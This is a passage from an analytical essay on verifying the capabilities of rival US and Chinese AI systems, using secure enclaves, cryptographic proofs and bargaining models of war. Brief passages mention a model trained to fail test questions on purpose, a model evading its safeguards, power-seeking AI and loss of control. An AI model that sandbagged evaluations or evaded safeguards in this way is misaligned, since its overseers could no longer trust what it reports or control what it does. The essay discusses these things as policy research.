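If the hardware is sound, the result shows that the model in the enclave earned the score without human help, which makes it much better evidence than answers sent by email. A single score also reveals little, because a whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information. But the leakage adds up over repeated tests, since 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million.

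*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) limits the number of questions for this reason. In its design, an AI auditor inside the enclave reads confidential code and answers an outsider's questions about it, so the outsider can ask about things that a fixed test would miss. The quality of the answers depends heavily on the auditor. A small model can run entirely inside the enclave, but a more capable one such as GPT or Gemini runs elsewhere, so its provider sees some of the material. Beijing seems very unlikely to accept that for its most valuable code.

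*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that attestation shows which code ran but does not show that the code disclosed only what it should have. So both sides would have to check the testing program itself for flaws or hidden channels. The paper also warns that the timing of computing jobs can reveal a research strategy even when the data and the model stay sealed.

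A state that wants to seem less capable can load a weaker model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) discusses ways to catch such a switch and expects minimal versions soon, but warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similar view. Cloud companies already sell attestation to customers who share machines, but securing a chip against a government with physical access to it is much harder. The paper says the gap between these two levels of security "remains substantial but is narrowing".

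China and the United States would also each have reason to distrust an enclave chip made by the other. Designing a chip that both trust could take years. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a verification system that rival states could quickly add to their existing data centres.

### Proving a score with cryptography

A cryptographic proof would let a state keep the model on its own computers without requiring the rival to trust a chip. The state first publishes a commitment, a short string of digits computed from all the model's parameters. The commitment doesn't reveal the parameters, but the state can't change them later without the rival finding out. The rival then sends its questions. The state runs the model and returns the score, and the rival issues random challenges about the computation and checks the replies. The state must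 commit before it sees the questions, because otherwise it could train the model on them.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses this sequence of commitment, challenge and response to show that a specific model produced an output. Random checks work because a cheat cannot predict which steps will be checked. If a state falsified 1% of the steps in a computation and its rival checked 500 at random, the rival would miss the fraud only 0.7% of the time. But one false step in a billion might be enough to change an answer, and 500 checks would almost certainly miss it. More demanding proof systems catch such errors by encoding the computation so that a single error affects a large part of what the rival checks.

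The more demanding systems also take more computing. Ideally, a proof would be quick to check and reveal only that the claim is true. But *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites results that limit how quickly a proof can be checked when the computation uses outside sources, even if the proof doesn't have to keep anything private. That could matter for AI agents, which often search the web or use other software.

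Even a sound proof can leak information. The time a state takes to produce it, for instance, may depend on the secret system, although *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* notes that standard countermeasures exist. It is also hard to establish that a proof system reveals nothing beyond the claim being proved. A computer has checked much of the mathematics behind *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for checking the output of commercial AI services, but not a complete argument that version 1.0 meets this standard.

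A state could also game the test by entering many models and reporting only the best result. Suppose it commits to 20 models, each of which gets half the questions right on average. On a test of 100 questions, the best one will typically get about 59 right if the models' mistakes are independent. The rival should ask to see every result or allow only one commitment. Even an honest result shows only that the state has the model. A state that had stolen it would do just as well, but might be unable to build the next one.

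### Why a test sets only a minimum

All of these methods can establish a minimum for what a state's AI can do, but not a maximum, because a state can hide an ability it has but can't demonstrate one it lacks. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) builds this assumption into a formal model. A genuine score of 80 shows that the state has a model able to score at least 80, but the state may have a better one elsewhere that no examination of the submitted model will reveal.

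Even the submitted model may be capable of more than its score suggests. Its owner could have trained it to fail certain questions. An honest owner may not know its full abilities either. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), written after a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, notes that new abilities often come to light only after further testing, and proposes that countries test models together. MIRI judges that in 2026 AI's abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

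So proof is most useful to a state whose rival underrates it. In the earlier gamble, if a strong B had proved its strength, A would have asked for less and avoided the war. Yet B would have had no reason to go to the trouble of proving it, since B does equally well either way. The whole gain goes to A, so A would do well to offer B a slightly larger share in return for proof, if B could trust A to keep the offer open afterwards.

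Reassurance is harder, because to prove that it has no stronger model, a state would have to account for every computer that could have trained or stored one. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking agreements between rival states, leaves out data centres that the checker does not know about. It describes this as a very important problem whose solutions look more political than technical. Watching the computers that a state has declared does not help much either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that even an inspector standing next to a computer learns almost nothing about what it is doing.

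Chip counts can put a rough limit on what a hidden programme could train. But better algorithms can get more from the same chips, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed, so a limit on computing power does not set a firm limit on ability.

### Access that reassures and exposes

Reassuring a rival therefore tends to require access to sites and records as well as a test. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) models what happens when such access is also useful for fighting.

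In the model, A and B bargain repeatedly over a prize. B can spend money trying to acquire new arms, which may fail, and chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. Monitoring sometimes misses an attempt to arm but never raises a false alarm. If B opens up, A is more likely to notice that B is arming, but A also learns things that improve its own prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

Coe and Vaynman found that without a deal, B stays closed because A would use what it learned to offer worse terms or to attack. B isn't trying to hide that it is arming, since A already expects it to arm.

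The access needed to catch cheating can narrow the range of deals that both states would accept. In the earlier example of the disputed prize, A could expect 0.5 from war and the bargaining range ran from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose access would show A which sites to strike first, raising its expected payoff from war by 0.1. A would then keep to a deal only if it received at least 0.6. B could still refuse access and fight on the original terms, so it would concede no more than 0.7, and the range would be half as wide. If access raised A's payoff by 0.3, A would need at least 0.8 and no division would suit both. Lighter monitoring would expose less, but it might not catch enough cheating to make the deal worth signing.

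In the model, if access revealed nothing useful in war, some level of imperfect monitoring would always be enough to support a deal. A deal is still possible if the tradeoff between transparency and security is mild, but not if it is too severe for either side. Even then, a state can refuse access and the deal can still hold if its rival can monitor it well enough from outside. For example, satellite counts of data centres might support an agreement on their size, but would do little for one on secret research.

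Coe and Vaynman also considered a different explanation for the arms agreements of the 1920s and 1930s, that states wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones, but found little support for it in conference transcripts or internal British and American discussions. Their model fits AI less closely than it fits those agreements. In the model, the danger of openness is defeat in a conflict, whereas a state that opens its AI laboratories may worry as much about losing trade secrets. The model's logic still applies if those secrets would help a rival win the AI race.

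### When better analysis narrows the range

AI might ease the tradeoff by helping inspectors learn more from limited access. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that it could also make matters worse. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. A joint technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for closer access if something looked wrong.

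Training clusters are easier to monitor than biological research, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research and the military. To confirm that a training run stayed below the threshold, inspectors might want to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. Inspectors could also learn from this how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

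The same analysis that detects a forbidden run can also extract sensitive information from seemingly harmless records. Routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and publications. The inspected state also has to consider what a future AI system could infer from stored records. It therefore hands over less, which leaves the other side less sure that it is complying. The other side then asks for more access, and the inspected state becomes more worried about spying.

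Politics can speed up this cycle. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept rather than a scientific threshold. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it, and so to demand more intrusive checks.

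Better analysis could widen or narrow the bargaining range. In the example, access raises A's payoff from war by 0.1 and leaves a range of 0.1. If AI let inspectors catch as much cheating with half the data, and half the data was half as useful in war, the range would widen to 0.15. But if AI also made each piece of data three times as useful to A's military, the range would shrink to 0.05. Daley gives good reasons to expect both effects, but no evidence about which is larger.

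Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitors should collect the fact they need separately from everything around it, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on, rather than having to trust them. Before any agreement, technical teams would measure how much the monitoring system leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He says this does not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state, which he regards as conjecture.

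He also wants experts to test ways of cheating under assumptions that both sides accept in advance, and to publish the range of uncertainty without the methods. That would make it harder for opponents of a deal to invent a new technical objection whenever agreement was close. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would need much shorter cycles of development and testing, perhaps starting with unofficial or parallel national exercises.

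Some of that preparation has begun. On 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which compares approaches based on oversight, cryptographic proof and infrastructure. It finds that the available methods vary in maturity and calls for more testing. A state could also start alone. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how a government can offer evidence of its restraint without a treaty. The government would control what it revealed, but a rival would wonder what it had left out.

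Daley's proposed agreement would appeal to both governments only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A government that was ahead and expected its lead to become permanent would lose by giving its rival early warning, no matter how well the monitors protected its secrets. Better proof of what each side's AI can do today would not show how long a lead will last.

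## What if neither side knows where AI is heading?

Even if Washington and Beijing could each prove what their AI can do today, neither could say how quickly AI will advance, how much the leading side will gain, or whether developers will keep control of their systems. Nobody knows the answers, so neither spying nor full disclosure would remove this shared uncertainty.

### The same ignorance, different guesses

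Shared uncertainty does not by itself prevent a deal. Suppose A would win a conflict with probability 0.8 if AI advances fast and 0.3 if it advances slowly, and both sides think the two speeds are equally likely. Both then put A's chance of winning at 0.55. If each side would lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting, A will accept no less than 0.45 and B will concede up to 0.65. The range of acceptable deals is 0.2 wide, the same as if both knew how fast AI would advance.

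Not knowing who would win can even help the two sides reach a deal. Fearon noted that states that dislike risk have a range of acceptable deals even when fighting costs them nothing. For example, if A and B each value a share of the prize at its square root, a 0.55 chance of winning everything is worth the same to A as a guaranteed share of 0.30, and B's 0.45 chance is worth a guaranteed 0.20. Both would then accept any division that gives A between 0.30 and 0.80.

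Bargaining can fail when the two sides make different guesses about AI progress. If A thinks fast progress is 80% likely and B thinks it is 20% likely, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A then needs a share of at least 0.6, but B will concede no more than 0.5, so there is no bargaining range. The gap between their estimates, 0.3, exceeds their combined losses from fighting, 0.2. Disagreement has this effect only when the sides are optimistic about their own chances. If A put its chance at 0.4 and B put it at 0.7, any division that gave A between 0.3 and 0.8 would suit both.

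A shared danger can partly offset the gap between the two sides' estimates. In the earlier race example, each side lost 0.05 by racing, and there was a 0.2 chance of an accident that destroyed the prize. If A puts its chance of winning that race at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.4, both would still accept a deal that gives A between 0.51 and 0.57 of the prize. But both sides have to believe in the danger. If A puts the risk of an accident at only 0.05, it needs about 0.62, which is more than B would concede.

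### Can rational states disagree?

Fearon argued that fully rational states disagree only if they have different information. He relied on the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. On this view, A's 0.7 and B's 0.4 must rest on different facts, and A and B would reach a single figure if they pooled them. Analysts who disagree about the same evidence because the problem is too complex for them are not fully rational in this strict sense.

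In *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, Smith and Stam (2004) model rational states that start with different priors, or beliefs held before seeing any evidence. In their model, a dispute is less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one, presumably because a long war gives both sides more evidence about who would win. Rivals in an AI race have no such evidence to learn from because there has been no earlier race.

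Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay (2005) objected in *The Common Priors Assumption* that this explained too little. They argued that different priors are really differences in information if they come from education, culture or experience, and that it is unclear what they are otherwise. Smith and Stam (2006) replied in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* that their own approach was useful for studying how rational rivals settle a disagreement by fighting.

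The two critics then challenged the broader idea that wars happen because both sides expect to do well. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) imagine that Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own number, and decide whether to bet that it is the higher one. Each pays a small fee to bet, and the bet goes ahead only if both agree. Suppose each is willing to bet on a 4, 5 or 6. If Bob agrees, his number is at least 4, so Alice cannot win with a 4. The same is true for Bob, so each needs at least a 5. But then a 5 cannot win either, and two 6s would tie, which isn't worth the fee, so they never bet. A government that sees its rival ready to fight should likewise suspect that the rival has good reason to be confident, and settle.

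Their proof holds even for leaders who ignore bad news. However, it assumes that both sides start from the same priors, that war happens only if both choose it, and that either can fall back on a settlement until the last moment.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, defended the older view. They argued that peace, like war, requires both sides to agree, whereas Fey and Ramsay let one side impose a settlement that its rival likes less than war. In a longer working paper (2010), they pointed out that if one side could do this, the United States could have won the second phase of the Iraq war by declining to fight the insurgents.

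Slantchev and Tarar hold that optimism leads to war through gambles like the one in the earlier example, where A demanded 0.8 because B was probably weak. Fey and Ramsay had replied that once B refused, A would know B was strong and would want to improve its offer. But one refusal may not show that B is strong. Suppose B is equally likely to be weak, middling or strong, with a 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 chance of winning respectively, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A's best first demand is 0.85. If B refuses, A learns only that B is not weak. If A can then make one more demand, its best choice is to gamble again by demanding 0.6, which a strong B would also refuse.

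Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, showed that when either side can start a war, war can occur without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism does not always lead to war. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, defended mutual optimism as an explanation for war, arguing that states find it hard to work out an enemy's motives.

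Fey and Ramsay conceded in 2007 that states with different priors might go to war, and this is the most useful part of the dispute for AI. They also proved that any such case is equivalent to one in which the states share priors but process information imperfectly, so the choice between the two descriptions is "largely one of taste". Under either description, A and B may not close the gap between 0.7 and 0.4 by exchanging secrets.

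### Speed, advantage and control

This kind of disagreement seems likely over AI, because people who read the same published research already disagree widely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect this within a decade, and a few say it has already happened. Sceptics answer that even brilliant inventions must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

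The three risks in the paper's title are that a rival overtakes the state that started the race, that the race leads to war, and that people lose control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than they are. The size of each risk depends on things neither government knows. Some writers believe the first state to build superintelligence could take over the world, or at least find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers. Others expect espionage to erase any lead. Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. On control, 40% of AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

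Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike aircraft or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. The chips it runs on are easier to assess than its abilities, since satellites can help to count them. Washington and Beijing could both accept Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger and still disagree about how much power those chips will bring. A secret cyberattack could widen the disagreement, since a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. The two sides could then go to war, each believing that it had a good chance of winning.

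The paper does not estimate how much the two governments' beliefs differ. It finds little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. This might mean that Beijing expects less from superintelligence than Washington does, or only that Beijing says less about it. Doubt may also reduce tension, because officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction have little reason to attack a rival to prevent it. But they also have little reason to guard against losing control of it.

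### When uncertainty favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled how uncertainty affects the choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, but a racing rival gains on it.

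The result depends on four quantities:

- C, the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely
- W, the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything
- Δ, how far one state leads the other
- σ, the uncertainty about whether a lead will decide the race

Racing against a rival that has paused helps a state less when the outcome is harder to predict. If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ measures how unpredictable the outcome is. If only one state races, racing alone multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). Between equals, that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% when σ is 0.1, but only to 68% when σ is 0.2.

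The paper's formulas give these results when the winner takes everything:

| Lead (Δ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both racing is stable if C is | Both pausing is stable if C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | below 8.9 | above 1.6 |
| None | 0.2 | below 2.2 | above 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | never | above 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | below 0.2 | above 1.9 |

"Stable" means neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. In the first row, if losing control is three times as bad as winning is good, both outcomes are stable, so each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause. In the third row, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing unless C is above 3.9. In every row, a joint pause becomes easier as the winner takes less.

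Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In their equations, though, one state always wins, so σ measures how well a lead predicts the winner. The 15% risk is their own reading of surveys whose answers vary widely. More importantly for bargaining, they give both states the same value of C and assume that both know it. They leave differing beliefs to future work and only conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would also favour a pause. Other models address the effect of that uncertainty directly.

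They also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is growing, citing polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. But governments do not always share the public's worries, and Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned with human aims.

### Forecasts that both sides share

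AI forecasting could help first by showing where the two sides disagree. A and B in the example agree about what would happen if progress were fast or slow, and disagree only about which is more likely. Negotiators who argue over a single figure for relative power might never notice this. If both sides agreed on the structure of a joint model, they could change one assumption at a time to see which one caused their disagreement. An AI system could run thousands of versions of the model and look for evidence that would distinguish between them.

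Suppose both sides accept that a certain research result is four times as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow. If that result arrives, A's estimate of its own chance rises from 0.70 to 0.77, and B's estimate of A's chance rises from 0.40 to 0.55. The gap is still slightly too wide for a deal. A second, independent result of the same kind moves the estimates to 0.79 and 0.70, which opens a bargaining range. This works only if the two sides agree in advance what the evidence would mean, which may be easier before either knows whom it will favour.

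Without that agreement, shared evidence can make rational rivals' estimates diverge. Fey and Ramsay's 2005 comment includes an example, given here with the roles reversed. There are six equally likely scenarios, and A wins in two of them. Private intelligence has narrowed A's list to three scenarios and B's to a different three. Each list includes one scenario in which A wins, so both sides put A's chance of winning at a third. A joint study then rules out a scenario in which A loses, which was on A's list but not on B's. A's estimate rises to a half, while B's stays at a third. If fighting costs each side 0.1, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.03.

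A forecast that both sides accept can also be wrong. If both believe that A's chance of winning is 0.55 and divide the prize accordingly, they will have a deal even if the true figure is 0.35. The deal will last until B learns that fighting would bring it 0.55 instead of the 0.45 it agreed to.

A shared mistake about the chance of an accident could be worse. In the earlier example where racing earned each side 0.05, a 0.05 chance of an accident left no bargaining range. If the true chance were 0.2, both sides would accept a deal that gave A between 0.53 and 0.63. Two governments relying on the same optimistic forecast would miss these deals, and they would have no disagreement to alert them to the error.

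Separate forecasts give some protection. If two forecasters each miss a danger 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they use the same model, both will miss it 20% of the time, and the figure may be nearly as high for two models trained on much the same data. Rendall and colleagues also warn that AI can pick up human biases from its training data, that adversaries can manipulate it, and that officials may rely on it too much in a crisis.

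Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which is about conflict between people and AI systems, recommends designing AI to analyse information in similar ways to humans so that the two sides are less likely to disagree. A shared forecasting method might help rival states for the same reason, but it would also give them the same blind spots. They would do better to keep their own forecasts alongside the joint one and investigate any differences.

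### Deals that depend on what happens

Rivals who cannot agree on a forecast may still agree on what to do in each case. A and B could sign a deal that gives A 0.8 of the prize if progress is fast and 0.3 if it is slow. A expects 0.7 from this deal and 0.6 from fighting, while B expects 0.6 and 0.5. Each expects to gain 0.1 by signing, even though no fixed division would suit both.

Such a deal is partly a bet, and a rival's eagerness to bet can be a warning. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, showed that if two people share priors, discussing a bet reveals enough of their private information to make it unacceptable. This result is less discouraging for A and B, because a deal also spares them the losses of fighting. New information would change the terms, but they would still have a reason to make some deal. They may hold back even if their priors differ. Morris, in *Risk,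 Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, found that when two such people also have private information, there can be a range of odds at which neither will bet either way.

The two sides also need an event that both can check. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) studies deals in which private information becomes public or verifiable by the time the parties have to carry them out. "Fast progress" is too vague to check. A score on an agreed test would be clearer, but a state that stood to gain from a high score could train its models for the test or speed up its research. Ideally, neither side could bring about the event, but that is hard to arrange when they do most of the research.

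The states could agree that both will slow down if a joint test finds a particular warning sign, such as a model evading its safeguards. Disagreement about the risk makes this easier to sign, because a government that thinks the sign unlikely expects to give up little, while one that thinks it likely gets the protection it wants. A bet that people will lose control of AI wouldn't work, because no one could collect on it.

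### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Good forecasts could also make a fair deal harder to reach. Suppose each state has an even chance of ending up ahead, and whoever is ahead would win a conflict with probability 0.9. Before they know who will be ahead, a rule that gives the leader 0.7 of the prize and the other state 0.3 is worth 0.5 to each. Conflict is worth only 0.4 because each state loses 0.1 by fighting, so both would sign. Once they know who is ahead, the leader expects 0.8 from conflict and would reject the same rule. It would still accept a deal, but only one that left its rival with 0.2 or less.

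The moratorium model gives a similar result. When σ is 0.1, a joint pause between equals is stable if C is above 1.6, but if one state leads by 0.3, C has to be above 3.9.

Washington and Beijing do have some idea of who is ahead, however. DeepSeek's founder put China's AI industry six to 18 months behind the US, and a government that believes it is ahead has less to gain from rules that don't depend on who leads. But that estimate doesn't show who will be ahead after the next change in algorithms or chip supply, so agreeing early still has some advantage.

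Some measures would benefit both states, whichever one leads. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants a rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has reason to share methods for keeping control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rules about dividing the gains from AI are more fragile, because the state that turns out to be ahead will have a reason to break them.

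## Can AI help rivals make promises they will keep?

A government that promises to share the gains from AI may break its word once it is ahead. Better information does not solve this commitment problem, because both sides may already know the promise will not hold.

Better information can even bring war closer. For much of the 1930s, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made growing concessions in the hope of satisfying him. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. With better analysis, Britain might have gone to war sooner without finding any deal that both sides would have kept.

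### Why a declining state may fight now

Powell traced such wars to power shifts that are both large and fast. In a simple example, A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and B is growing stronger. A war now would settle both periods and cost each side 0.2. A would win with probability 0.7, so fighting now is worth 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 to A and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to B. In the second period, A's chance of winning will be only 0.2, and a war would again cost each side 0.2. B will make the offer in that period.

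To keep the peace, B can give A the whole first prize, worth 1. In the second period, A would get 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 by fighting, so B has no reason to offer it anything. Peace is therefore worth 1 to A, less than the 1.2 it expects from war, so A attacks. Both sides know all these figures, yet the war wastes 0.4 that they could have shared.

B would be willing to promise A 0.3 of the second prize. A would then have 1.3 and B 0.7, so both would do better than by fighting. But B would keep the 0.3 for itself when the second period came, and A can see this in advance. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, A could get 0.3 by fighting in the second period, so B would give A that much to avoid a war. Peace would then be worth 1.3 to A without any promise. If A's chance fell below 0.4, A would do better to fight in the first period unless it had a promise it could trust.

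Under Powell's general condition, war is rational when the power shift is large enough relative to the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In one version of his model, there is no final period, the declining state makes the offers, and both sides care almost as much about the future as the present. In that version, a war that destroys a fifth of everything is rational if the declining state's chance of winning is about to drop by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no drop is large enough to make it rational. That should make nuclear powers cautious, although a government might hope to stop a rival's AI project with an attack that destroys much less.

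Continuing to talk can itself shift power if there is an advantage in striking first. In the earlier dispute over a single prize, A would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. If attacking first adds 0.15 to either side's chance of winning, A expects 0.65 of the prize's value from a surprise attack and B expects 0.45. These add up to more than the whole prize, so no division would stop both from attacking. Cyber weapons might create this pressure, since a weapon that exploits a software flaw stops working once the rival fixes the flaw.

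Powell also describes a problem that can arise without a shift in power. Suppose A and B would each get half of a prize worth 1 per period, but each must spend 0.15 per period on arms to deter the other. Peace is then worth 0.35 per period to each side. A war would destroy a fifth of the prize, but the winner would no longer need to spend on arms, so an even chance of winning is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Both would prefer to disarm, but neither can promise not to attack a disarmed rival. If AI cut the cost of watching and deterring the other side to 0.05, peace would be worth 0.45, which is more than either side could expect from war.

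Commitment problems inside a country can also prevent a peaceful settlement. Suppose state A would win a war with probability 0.7, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. A could then expect 0.63 from fighting, and its rival would concede up to 0.73 to avoid it. But A's leaders take 90% of whatever the state has if they stay in power and 10% if they lose it, and their chance of staying in power is 50% after a settlement and 80% after a victory. They would therefore need a settlement of at least 0.93, which is more than the rival would concede. The opposition could make a smaller settlement acceptable by promising the leaders a generous share if they lost power, but the leaders would not believe the promise. An AI delegate that bargained for the country's interests would therefore propose deals that its own government rejected.

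### A rival that could no longer lose

In an AI race, B might be the state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and A the state that could still stop it. Normally, a state that breaks its word risks losing trade, allies and future deals. It may also hesitate to fight a weak opponent, because even an easy war would do it some harm. A decisive advantage would remove most of these restraints, so whether B kept its earlier promises would depend on its goodwill.

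Even enormous gains from AI might not solve the problem. Suppose a war now would still be worth 1.2 to A and would stop B's project, while peace would let AI raise the second prize from 1 to 10. A would need only 0.2 of that 10, or 2%, to prefer peace. B could easily give A that share but could not prove that it would.

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts of the kind that might provoke a preventive war "exceedingly rare". An AI-driven shift may never come, but a rival has to decide what to do before it knows whether one will, and it could attack to prevent an advantage that was never technically possible.

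*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing to build superintelligence also give a reason not to race. That case assumes that superintelligence would overwhelm other countries' militaries, including their nuclear deterrents, and that governments understand this. If so, a rival has reason to attack before the superintelligence is built. It might use a cyberattack, conventional weapons or even a small nuclear strike against data centres and chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited.

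The racing state could avoid this danger if its rival did not understand what was at stake, but then the two would not be racing. It could try to hide its progress, but a project of that size would be hard to conceal. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would mean a close race with little time for safety. Better security could stop spies from stealing the research and erasing the lead, but the rival may then turn to force. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, though players risk much less than governments do.

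They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it believed the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. They doubt that any realistic penalty for breaking a promise could outweigh a state's concern for its survival, so they rely on verification, which they say need not be perfect.

How good it must be depends on what happens to a state that holds back alone. The payoffs below are invented:

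| Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Confidence needed that the rival is holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 2 | −100 | 1 | 93% |
| 10 | 2 | −100 | −90 | 56% |

Katzke and Futerman's view is closest to the last row, because they expect a race to bring war or a loss of control. An official who thinks a race is survivable but coming second is not would be in the middle row and would demand far better evidence. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is doubtful if the same cluster serves commercial customers, researchers and the military, as it might under the agreement Daley considered. To be useful, evidence of cheating must also arrive while the other state can still respond.

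### Can a state show that it would hold back?

A state could try to convince its rival that it would not abuse its lead in AI, rather than give up that lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival.

In the model, A is about to gain a decisive advantage and is either restrained or aggressive, but only A knows which. A first sends a costly signal of restraint. B then chooses whether to start a preventive war. If B waits, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose each side would lose 1 in a war, B would lose 5 if dominated, and an aggressive A would gain 3 by dominating B.

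A cannot prove that it is restrained by spending money on a gesture, even with a more persuasive negotiator. A restrained A would pay up to 1 to avoid the war, but an aggressive A would pay up to 4, because it would also gain 3 later. B therefore learns nothing from any payment a restrained A would make. Patell and Guest found the same when A pays later or in instalments, as long as it owes the money whatever it does.

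A penalty that applies only if A uses its advantage can remove B's need to attack. If the penalty is at least 3, even an aggressive A will hold back. B still does not know which kind of government it faces. It learns this from the penalty only in the unusual case where the penalty is at least 4 and an aggressive A would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused.

Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties would be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might have little influence over a country that no longer needed them. They also doubt that a government's intentions would stay the same. In the example, B will wait only if it sees at most a 20% chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive, because domination is five times as bad as war. In their own model, however, a large enough penalty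 restrains aggressive governments too, so a change in intentions is dangerous only if the new government wants dominance more than it fears the penalty.

A's signals of restraint can be less convincing if B also doubts that A could gain a decisive advantage. B might see a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 40% chance that A would then get it, and a 50% chance that A would use it to dominate B. Together these make a 10% chance of domination, which is below the 20% at which B would attack. If the first two probabilities each rose to 90%, the chance of domination would be about 40%, and to prevent an attack A would have to persuade B that the chance of A using its advantage this way was below 25%. The advantage might also be temporary, in which case A would need to reassure B only until B caught up.

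Patell and Guest look for measures that might add up to enough:

- Regular diplomacy could show whether American aims were changing and whether Beijing believed the assurances, though talk is cheap.
- The president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty.
- The Pentagon could stop hiding AI-derived weapons in "waived" programmes, which only a handful of members of Congress hear about.
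- Congress could demand a say before any first strike, including a covert one.

The wording of new rules would matter. A 2014 bill to strengthen consultation between Congress and the president covered combat operations by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might take an hour and involve no soldiers, so the bill would not have covered it. New rules could also backfire, because a government that carefully regulated a weapon might seem close to having it.

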